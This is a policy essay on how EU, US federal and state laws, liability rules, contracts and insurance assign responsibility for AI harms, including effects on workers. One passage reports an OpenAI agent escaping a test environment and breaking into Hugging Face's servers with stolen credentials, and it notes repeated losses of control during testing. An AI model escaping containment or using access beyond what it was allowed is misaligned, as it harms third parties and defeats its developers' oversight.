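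In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft federal law that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That same month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026).

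Anthropic was circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

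These thresholds resemble California's, but California uses them to determine which dangers a laboratory must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic can fairly reply that SB 53 does not let officials block a model at all. But a risk can be grave without being imminent, and by the time an official can prove that it is imminent, there may be little time to act.

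After safety advocates criticized the bill, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Congress does not appear to have passed either bill by early December 2026, so the New York and Colorado laws remain due to start on 1 January. The provisions Politico reported concern laboratories and evaluators. A federal law that overrode Colorado's rules without replacing them would reduce loan applicants' rights and the bank's duties.

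### One loan agent under four laws

The table shows how the laws apply to the bank's loan agent if the model is powerful enough to trigger the EU's systemic-risk duties and the laboratory is a large frontier developer.

| Task | EU, from December 2027 for high-risk duties | Colorado, from January 2027 | California now, New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Laboratory: systemic risks. Software firm: the agent's risks and conformity. Bank: effects on fundamental rights | No impact assessment | Laboratory: catastrophic risks |
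| Inform | Laboratory tells software firm; software firm tells bank; bank tells applicants | Software firm tells bank; bank tells applicants and explains refusals | Laboratory publishes its framework and reports on new models |
| Oversee | Software firm builds the controls; bank appoints trained staff | Bank offers human review of refusals | No duty to oversee the bank's use |
| Log | Software firm builds in logging; whoever controls the logs keeps them | Software firm and bank keep compliance records for three years | No duty to log the bank's use |
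| Report | Bank tells software firm and authority; software firm tells authority; laboratory tells AI Office | No incident reports in the official summary | Laboratory reports safety incidents to the state |

Almost none of the duties in the EU and Colorado columns would apply to the stolen-card agent. The software firm would have to design the agent so that callers know they are talking to a machine, the laboratory would still have its duties for the model, and the bank would have to support its staff's AI literacy. The rest would depend on data protection, consumer and banking law, and on the bank's own risk managers.

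### Instructions that the bank did not write

The bank's duties in the EU depend on documents that the software firm controls. Suppose the instructions require a credit officer to review every refusal. If the agent refuses 20,000 people a year and each review takes 15 minutes, the bank needs 5,000 staff hours a year, or about three full-time employees. The software firm could add this requirement with little effort and reduce its own legal exposure. If the instructions were vague, the bank could follow them faithfully and still learn almost nothing about the agent's weaknesses.

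The rights assessment has the same problem because the bank must base its list of specific harms partly on what the software firm has disclosed. Colorado's law makes this dependence explicit. The bank must name the system, its version and its developer on request, but only to the extent that the developer has supplied the information. A developer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the bank that it is doing so. An applicant could therefore receive an explanation that meets the legal requirements but omits the reason for the refusal.

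Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that the law gives each company the tasks it is best placed to do, and that the 2026 amendments made the exchange of information easier to enforce. The amendments did strengthen the software firm's claims to information from the laboratory, but they helped the bank less. The new list, which covers documents, known failures and testing access, applies only to a company that has become a provider, so a bank that remains a deployer still has to rely on the instructions.

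Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, makes it unclear who has which duties. If the bank fine-tunes the loan agent on its own lending records and this counts as a substantial modification, the bank becomes the provider. Under the Act, a change is substantial if the software firm did not foresee or plan it in its conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the agent's purpose. The bank's legal role could therefore depend on what the software firm wrote in an assessment that the bank may never have seen.

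The test for the model is different. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the laboratory used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A bank that fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10²⁰ calculations would be about 33,000 times below the threshold, but even a small amount of fine-tuning could teach the agent to reject people from a particular district. The bank could then be fully responsible for the agent, while the laboratory remained responsible for the model even though the bank had changed its behaviour.

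Colorado's rule is simpler: a company becomes a developer when it deliberately changes a system's use so that the system starts to influence important decisions. A bank that fine-tunes an agent that already scores loans would probably not become a developer, so it would avoid a developer's paperwork. But the software firm's documents would then describe how the agent behaved before the bank changed it.

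### Too heavy, or too weak

Critics argue that the laws cost too much for what they achieve. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many technology companies said Colorado's 2024 law would lead firms to avoid doing business in the state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act while complaining that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. EU lawmakers themselves concluded that the compliance burden was heavier than expected. Small companies have the strongest complaint, since a firm with ten employees may have to write much the same documentation as one with ten thousand.

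The EU responded by simplifying the paperwork while keeping the duties. Small and medium-sized firms can use a shorter form for technical documentation, and the bank can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the work. Lawmakers maintain that the amendments do not reduce protection. That is hard to accept for people who will apply for loans before December 2027, when the Act's high-risk safeguards take effect, 16 months after the date set in the 2024 text.

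Other critics think the laws are already too weak. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries likely to use such systems are exempt and that people cannot sue over violations. Whether banks are exempt is less clear. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) reports that the new law removed exemptions for some federally regulated companies, but the official summary still lists an exemption for certain organisations that comply with other legal obligations. A lender can use the refusal notice that federal credit law already requires if it contains everything Colorado demands.

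The cost argument is plausible, but little evidence exists to test it. The EU regulation mentions data on the burden of AI literacy without giving a figure, and the warnings about Colorado's 2024 law were forecasts by companies that would have had to pay to comply. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, so nobody could measure what the annual assessments would have cost or how many unfair decisions they would have prevented.

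## Who pays after harm: liability, contracts and insurance

A company that breaks the AI Act may owe a fine, but the money goes to the state. Liability law, the companies' contracts with each other and insurance determine whether a harmed cardholder gets anything back and which company ultimately pays. These arrangements also affect how much harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for a failure has a reason to prevent it.

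### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

Economists who study law, such as Steven Shavell of Harvard, judge liability rules largely by their effect on prevention. They try to minimise the sum of the harm that occurs and the money spent on avoiding it. The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply should generally be liable, because it will then weigh the whole loss against the cost of the precaution.

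Suppose 500 firms use agents built on one laboratory's model, and each firm faces a 2% chance a year of a failure that costs £100,000. The expected annual loss is £2,000 per firm, or £1 million in total. The laboratory could halve the chance of failure with a fix that costs £200,000 a year. Each firm could also run its own check.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
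| The laboratory's fix | £200,000 | £500,000 | £300,000 gain |
| One firm's check | £1,500 | £1,000 | £500 loss |
| Checks by all 500 firms | £750,000 | £500,000 | £250,000 loss |

If only the firms are liable, none of them buys the check, because it costs more than it saves. The laboratory pays for none of the failures, so it has no direct reason to make the fix, although it may worry about its reputation. The losses therefore stay at £1 million a year. If the laboratory is liable, it spends £200,000 on the fix to avoid paying £500,000.

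The answer is less obvious when both sides can reduce the risk at a reasonable price. Suppose the check costs only £300 and halves the remaining risk.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Fix only | £200,000 | £500,000 | £700,000 |
| Checks only | £150,000 | £500,000 | £650,000 |
| Both | £350,000 | £250,000 | £600,000 |

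It is now best for the laboratory to make the fix and for the firms to run the checks. But if one side bears all the losses, only that side has a reason to act.

Splitting each loss equally also fails, because once one side acts, the other would spend more than it saves by acting too. If the firms already run their checks, the fix would prevent another £250,000 of losses, but the laboratory's half of that, £125,000, is less than the fix costs. If the laboratory has already made the fix, a check would prevent £500 of losses per firm, but the firm's half, £250, is less than the check costs.

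A rule based on conduct works better. If the laboratory must pay for failures only when it has not made the fix, it will make the fix to avoid paying. The firms then bear the remaining losses, so they buy the check. But a court can apply this rule only if it knows that the fix exists, what it costs and how well it works.

### Paying a developer to make the fix

In the first example, the firms could contract with the laboratory to pay for the fix even if the law did not make the laboratory liable. If each of the 500 firms paid £400, together they would cover the £200,000 cost, and each would cut its expected loss by £1,000. One very large customer could pay for the fix alone if its expected losses were at least as large as those of 200 of these firms combined.

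When there are many small customers, free riding makes a deal harder to reach. The laboratory would put the fix into a model that all its customers share, so a firm that refused to pay would save £400 and still get the fix, unless its refusal made the deal collapse. If most firms reason like this, the laboratory never collects the money. It could promise to make the fix only if all 500 firms pay, but then a single firm could block the deal.

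The laboratory could avoid the problem by selling the safer model at a higher price, but customers would have to know that it is safer. Failures are too rare for a customer to learn this from its own experience, so it would need the laboratory's test results and a reason to believe them.

A software firm that supplied 250 of the 500 users could bargain on their behalf, since the fix would save its customers £250,000 a year. It would have reason to if it were liable to them or could charge them for the fix.

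All this assumes that the firms bear the loss. If cardholders or job applicants bear it and the firms don't have to compensate them, none of the 500 firms has a financial reason to contribute even £1.

### Duty of care against strict liability

A company with a duty of care must take reasonable precautions, and it pays if its failure to do so causes harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. Product liability is a common form of strict liability, though the victim must normally still show that the product was defective.

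The software industry prefers a duty of care. *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, an article by the trade group BSA (Business Software Alliance), argues that lawmakers should give developers and deployers separate duties, based on what each can control, and hold them liable for failing to perform them. BSA objects that strict liability and product liability depend on outcomes, so a careful developer could pay for a customer's misuse. It compares this to holding an egg supplier liable when a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill, which it says would make no sense.

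That example works because any bakery can cook a pie properly at little cost. In the first example, the 500 firms have no such affordable precaution, but the supplier does. BSA's members would also pay more under strict liability. BSA pointed to Colorado's 2024 law, since repealed, under which a company that took certain listed steps would be presumed to have met its duty of care.

Sceptics of new liability rules can reply that ordinary law already lets people recover their losses when companies are careless, and that a stricter rule could keep useful systems off the market. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that strict liability for deployers would impede the use of AI agents unless companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They propose a legal registry for agents that they designed themselves.

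Advocates of strict liability focus on the harm that remains after a company has taken every reasonable precaution. Shavell showed in 1980 that a company liable only for carelessness has no reason to consider how much of a risky activity it does. A bank that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the remaining failures, whether its AI agents handle a thousand calls or a million. Under strict liability, it would pay for each failure and might decide that some calls are not worth automating. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that training and deploying the most advanced models should count as an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts already impose strict liability for such activities, which include blasting.

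Courts may also struggle to define reasonable care for a general-purpose model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that evaluators can test a credit-scoring program against the one task it was built for, while a general-purpose model has no such clear target. A judge deciding whether a laboratory had tested enough would have little to compare its tests with. However, a company cannot easily excuse itself by saying that its agent is unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues point out that the legal test is usually whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and that published incidents have made agents exceeding their instructions a foreseeable kind of harm.

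Another proposal would base the choice on how dangerous the system is and whether it has an owner. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard borrow from medieval English law on animals. An ordinary chatbot would be like a small dog, whose owner pays for the occasional bite. A system that ranks emergency patients would be like a dangerous dog, which stays with an accountable owner under closer regulation. Agents that are dangerous and beyond anyone's control would be like wolves, which medieval communities killed. The comparison is less helpful for the bank's agent, because the bank, the software firm and the laboratory could each claim that another was the owner.

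The two standards can lead to the same precautions. In the second example, the laboratory could be strictly liable unless a firm had skipped its check. The firms would then run the check to keep their right to compensation, and the laboratory would make the fix to reduce what it owed. The laboratory would pay the remaining £250,000, which the firms would bear under a duty of care. Strict liability is more attractive when victims cannot afford the remaining losses or cannot find out what precautions the developer took.

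### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write its rules into their own laws.

A victim can claim against the manufacturer, which for an AI system is normally its developer. The victim can also claim against the maker of a defective component if it made the product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. The laboratory's model would probably count as a component of the software firm's agent, so a victim could sue both companies and recover the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or another company in the chain can be liable. Free and open-source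 software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

The directive usually does not apply to deployers. However, a deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then makes it available to others or puts it into service.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, or the loss of personal rather than professional data. Purely financial loss and discrimination on its own do not qualify. Someone hurt by a faulty medical system could therefore claim, but a cardholder robbed through the bank's agent could not, nor could an applicant whom the loan agent unfairly refused.

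The court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. Blycha and colleagues note that the court considers reasonably foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can generally escape liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. This defence weakens the case for calling liability under the directive strict, and developers of frontier models may well use it, because they often cannot explain why a model fails.

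The directive also makes evidence easier to get. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

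### What the withdrawn directive would have covered

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims that depend on fault under national law, such as the refused loan applicant's. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence about a system suspected of causing harm. If a company had breached a relevant duty and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused that output.

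The proposal would have made fault easier to prove, including against deployers, whom the Product Liability Directive mostly does not cover, but it would not have made anyone strictly liable. Without it, the applicant depends on national rules of evidence, which differ between member states, and on rights under data protection and discrimination law.

Incidents during testing have revived the debate. In an interview in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute says several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law when large companies run experiments that harm others. These members include Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

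The members of Parliament have the better case on compensation. The AI Act can require companies to take precautions and punish those that don't, but it does not give victims a general right to damages. The Product Liability Directive does not clearly fill that gap. A model being tested internally may not have been put on the market or into service, and a company whose servers the model attacks cannot claim under the directive at all.

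### From an airline's chatbot to a laboratory's escaped agent

Courts are meanwhile applying older law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 case about the chatbot that misstated an airline's bereavement policy, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The Canadian tribunal held that the airline was as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how simple such a case can be when the victim needs to deal only with the deployer.

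A German case about Google's AI summaries produced a more detailed analysis. In January 2026, people searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested. The answer in the summary at the top of the results was yes, and the summary associated two publishing companies with dubious firms and subscription traps. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

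LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled for the publishers on most points on 28 May, and news of the judgment spread in June. Google had argued that it only displayed information from other websites, and so was liable only after someone told it about an obvious violation. The court rejected this for several reasons:

- The summary answered in its own words and with its own structure, so it was Google's own statement.
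- It contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources.
- Google could have compared the summary with those sources without contacting anyone.
- People can use the internet without AI summaries, so the special protection for search engines did not apply.
- The publishers could not sue the source websites, which had never made the claims.

Google also said that users could check the links. The court answered that a speaker can still be liable for a statement even if others can disprove it.

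The publishers won a court order banning the claims, but not damages. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats them. The publishers did not have to prove carelessness, because German law allows such orders against anyone who causes this kind of interference. They lost on two points, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. One was a claim about work with a debt collection agency, which the court considered too harmless to require Google to prove it true.

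The Munich ruling is preliminary. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal, and no appeal decision appears to have followed by early December. Germany's highest civil court may address the issue first in another case. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a May ruling from Hamm that imposed a similar duty under competition law and allowed an appeal to that court.

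Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces. This conclusion goes further than the judgment, because Google was both developer and deployer. The court held Google responsible partly because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and partly because only it could influence the algorithms. In the stolen-card case, the first reason would apply to the bank and the second mostly to the laboratory.

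Schneier welcomes the ruling because liability would push Google to correct errors. If companies were liable for an employee's statements but could avoid liability for the same statements by blaming an AI system, they would have another reason to replace employees. Schneier uses an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year to calculate that Google could be producing 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That assumes a summary for every search, so the true figure is probably lower. Most errors are harmless, but even if only one in a million caused legal harm, 16,000 a second would mean more than 1,300 harmful summaries a day.

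The American case *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a victim can sue the supplier as well as the deployer. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software, and alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. As Blycha and colleagues note, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that Mobley could pursue a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, meaning on their behalf. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The court did not decide in either order whether the software discriminates.

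If this theory succeeds, applicants could hold a supplier that screens them for many employers directly liable, even without a contract between them. That would put pressure on the supplier, which is best able to correct a fault in the shared software. It would not necessarily free the employers from liability, since they choose the tool and act on its results.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI involves no separate deployer. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November. The suit accuses OpenAI of developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and misleading the public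 about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has since published reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta relies on two old legal ideas, public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public, and unfair competition. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalty would be only about $200,000 if the court counted each occasion as one violation, but it could count them differently. The state's demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits could therefore matter much more. The case has just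 begun, and the court has not ruled on any of these claims.

### Indemnities, caps and exclusions

After a court decides who must pay the victim, contracts largely determine who bears the loss in the end. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a certain kind of claim. The software firm might protect the bank against copyright claims over the agent's output but not against claims from customers whom the agent misled. A liability cap limits the total that one party can recover from another, often to the fees it paid the other party over the past year.

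Liability caps can leave most of the cost with the deployer even when the fault was in the model. Suppose the bank has to pay its customers £5 million. Its contract with the software firm caps liability at £300,000, and the software firm's contract with the laboratory caps it at £100,000.

| Company | Pays | Recovers | Bears in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £5,000,000 | £300,000 | £4,700,000 |
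| Software firm | £300,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Laboratory | £100,000 | £0 | £100,000 |

The laboratory bears 2% of the loss. A low cap on liability also weakens its reason to prevent further losses. In the first example, the £200,000 fix prevents an average of five failures a year, so it is worth making only if the laboratory would otherwise pay at least £40,000 per failure. With a cap of £20,000 per failure, the laboratory would save money by not fixing the fault.

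Laboratories have a serious argument for capping their liability. A single fault could affect thousands of customers at once, and a supplier that charges a few pence per conversation cannot sensibly accept unlimited liability for what each customer does with the answers. But because one fault could affect so many customers, the laboratory's precautions are also very important.

A large bank can refuse a low cap on the supplier's liability, because the supplier wants its business and the bank has lawyers to negotiate. It might also demand a higher cap for security breaches or particular faults in the model. A credit union with thirty employees usually has to accept the standard terms or go without the product. Customers of either can rarely negotiate anything, as Wells Fargo's new terms for customers' own agents illustrate. Legislation sometimes protects the weaker party. Under the Product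 Liability Directive, for example, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, although companies can still divide the cost among themselves.

Insurance spreads the cost instead of assigning it to one company. Each of the 500 firms could pay a premium of, say, £2,600 a year instead of risking a loss of £100,000. Insurance can weaken firms' incentive to be careful, unless the insurer charges careful firms less. It can also partly solve the free-rider problem. An insurer that covered 250 of the firms would save £250,000 a year in claims if the laboratory made the fix, so it could pay the whole £200,000 and still gain. The solution is only partial because the insurer's competitors would also benefit without paying.

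The insurer faces a danger because the failures may not be independent. In an average year, ten of the 500 firms would claim a total of £1 million, which premiums of £1.3 million would cover. If one faulty update caused a failure at every firm, claims would total £50 million.

Insurers use exclusions to remove certain losses from a policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A small firm may discover an exclusion only when it makes a claim, while a large one can review the policy with a broker, buy separate AI cover or set aside its own money. Where insurers exclude AI losses and suppliers cap their liability, the deployer bears the remaining loss, or the victim does if the deployer goes bankrupt.

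### Duties in one company, records in another

Most of these rules work only if someone can establish what happened. A claim for breach of a duty of care requires proof of what a company did, and even strict product liability requires proof of a defect. The company that has to explain a decision often lacks the records to do so. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies that connect an AI service to their own systems often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or settings that shaped the result.

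In the stolen-card case, the records might be divided like this:

| Record | Who probably holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the call | Bank | What the thief said |
| Version of the model | Laboratory, perhaps the software firm | Whether an update came just before the theft |
| Instructions to the agent | Software firm | Whether they told the agent to accept partial answers |
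| Threshold for the identity check | Software firm or bank | Who chose to make the check lenient |
| Earlier reports of the same fault | Laboratory and software firm | Whether a supplier already knew |

The bank must answer to the cardholder but may hold only the recording of the call. It could use the recording to prove that the agent accepted half-right answers, but not to show whether the cause was the model, the instructions or the threshold. The bank would therefore struggle to recover its money from the responsible supplier. It cannot always repeat the call as a test, because the laboratory may have replaced the model. Piernot points out that even an unchanged model can behave differently as its inputs and the surrounding software change.

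Agents that delegate work make this harder. Weinstock told Farrar that one agent may distribute a task among thousands of others, and that afterwards no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Legal powers do not guarantee access to records either. Smalley reports that California alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A cardholder who lost £2,000 could not afford a similar investigation.

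A useful logging rule would require the companies to record the model version, instructions, retrieved documents, settings and any human intervention for each important decision, under one reference number that everyone in the chain could use. The laboratory would also have to keep a dated list of changes to its models. The bank could then ask each supplier for the records of a particular call. Such logs would cost money to keep and would contain personal data, so the rule would need limits on access and storage. They would also show only what the system did, not always why it did it.

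The AI Act's logging duties will help in high-risk cases, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the liable company, so the decisive log could be deleted well before the victim sues.

The Product Liability Directive penalises a company that withholds evidence it has, but this penalty does not apply to a company that never recorded the model version. The claimant could still ask the court to presume a defect because the case is technically complex, but would be less certain to succeed. A stronger rule would presume the disputed fact against any company that failed to keep a required log. Poor record-keeping, which may now be cheaper than good record-keeping, would then cost the company money.

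## Responsibility for effects on workers

Liability law compensates people when something has gone wrong, but a clerk can lose a job because the bank's card agent works well and takes over calls that clerks used to answer. That clerk usually has no defect or carelessness to complain of. Workers whom AI does not replace can also suffer, from software used to decide their shifts or dismissal, from closer monitoring, and from losing skills they no longer practise. The employer, usually the deployer, contributes to all of these effects.

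| Effect | Who causes it | Who can reduce it | Who now has a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions about workers | The employer, with the supplier that designed the scoring | The supplier by correcting the model, the employer by limiting its influence | Employers under discrimination and data protection law; employers and suppliers under the AI Act from December 2027 |
| Surveillance and pace of work | The employer, which sets the targets | Mostly the employer | Employers; in the EU also suppliers of emotion recognition |
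| Lost skills and misplaced blame | The employer, which assigns the checking, and the developer, whose design can make checking hard | The employer through practice and workload, the developer through better controls | Employers must train overseers of high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027; no AI-specific duty to preserve skills |
| Job loss | The employer, with a tool from the developer and pressure from competitors | The employer and the state | Employers must give notice of large layoffs, but generally not of a decision to stop hiring |

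### Decisions about shifts, discipline and dismissal

*Mobley v. Workday* may make suppliers of hiring software directly liable to applicants, but most newer duties fall on employers. Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. High-risk systems include those that help decide on hiring, promotion or dismissal, assign tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or evaluate their performance.

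This duty to inform workers begins on 2 December 2027. It gives them no right to negotiate, so an employer could announce a system one day and start using it the next, unless national law gives workers a say, as German law does through works councils. A program that plans shifts purely from sales forecasts can disrupt workers' weekends just as much, but it may fall outside the list because it does not use information about their behaviour or traits.

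Many workers know little about these systems. According to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), computer systems monitor the performance of 26.5% of EU workers and assign tasks to 27.4%. Only 18% of workers said their employer had explained its use of digital technology in detail, including the drawbacks and workers' rights.

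The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, stronger rights than warehouse workers managed by similar algorithms may have. The platform must tell them how it monitors them and makes decisions about them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask the platform to review such a decision, and it must reply in writing within two weeks. The deadline for member states to write these rules into national law is 2 December 2026.

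California will restrict automated dismissals in all kinds of employment from 1 July 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result, tell the worker in writing, and describe the worker's own data on request. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

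The reversed burden of proof helps workers, who rarely hold the records. The human review could be weak, because the reviewer may confirm a score using the same data that produced it. If the software mistakes a clerk's long calls with distressed customers for idle time, a reviewer who opens the same log may make the same mistake. The human-review rule does not cover pay or shifts, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

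### Monitoring and the pace of work

The employer chooses what to measure and what target to set, so it has the most control over surveillance. It can also make work more demanding without meaning to. Suppose half of a clerk's calls take three minutes and half take nine. The average is six minutes, so the clerk can answer ten calls an hour. If an AI agent takes over all the short calls, the rest average nine minutes and the clerk can answer fewer than seven. If the manager leaves the target at ten, the clerk cannot meet it, even though the software has not failed.

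*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an EU survey of small and medium-sized companies in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management (software that directs or evaluates workers). It also cites a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, that associated algorithmic performance monitoring with greater job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This association doesn't show that monitoring causes these problems, because employers may monitor more closely in jobs that were already stressful.

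Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned both developers and employers from selling or using AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not track anger in its employees' voices, but the ban does not stop it from tracking anger in its customers' voices. The ban also does not cover software that guesses a worker's mood from written messages, because text is not biometric data.

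California has passed a similar restriction, Assembly Bill 1883, which limits AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Few specific rules govern most other monitoring by American employers. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026) that there were "literally no rules of the road".

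Data protection law limits what European employers can do with personal data, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to address this by requiring employers to assess risks to health, equality and autonomy before and during a system's use, and to suspend harmful systems. Employers would remain responsible for software they bought, and its suppliers would also be responsible for flaws.

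The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five areas for possible action. Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president responsible for the proposal, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December 2026. In July, Pape cautioned in *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026) that the Commission might not propose new measures in every area. After the Commission adopts a proposal, the Parliament and member states would still have to agree on it.

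Employers can reasonably object that another set of assessments would burden small firms, which already have to deal with the AI Act and data protection law. But consulting workers need not make a system less productive. Aloisi and De Stefano describe an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality, though three firms are too few to show that this would happen generally.

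### Lost skills and misplaced blame

People who rely on AI for a task may become worse at doing it themselves. The clearest evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it to help spot growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

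An employer can limit deskilling by having staff regularly work without the system, although this takes time. The developer has less influence, but it could design a tool that prompts a doctor to enter a judgment before it displays a result. The European Parliament's resolution names deskilling as a risk, but the AI Act's training duties concern the ability to oversee a system, not the skills people had before they used it.

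Loss of skill matters more if the same people must catch the system's mistakes. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly approves one card replacement in 500, and a clerk must confirm 100 approvals a day. The clerk will see one error per working week on average, and could approve everything without looking and still be right 99.8% of the time. But if a thief gets a card this way, the clerk will be on record as having approved it.

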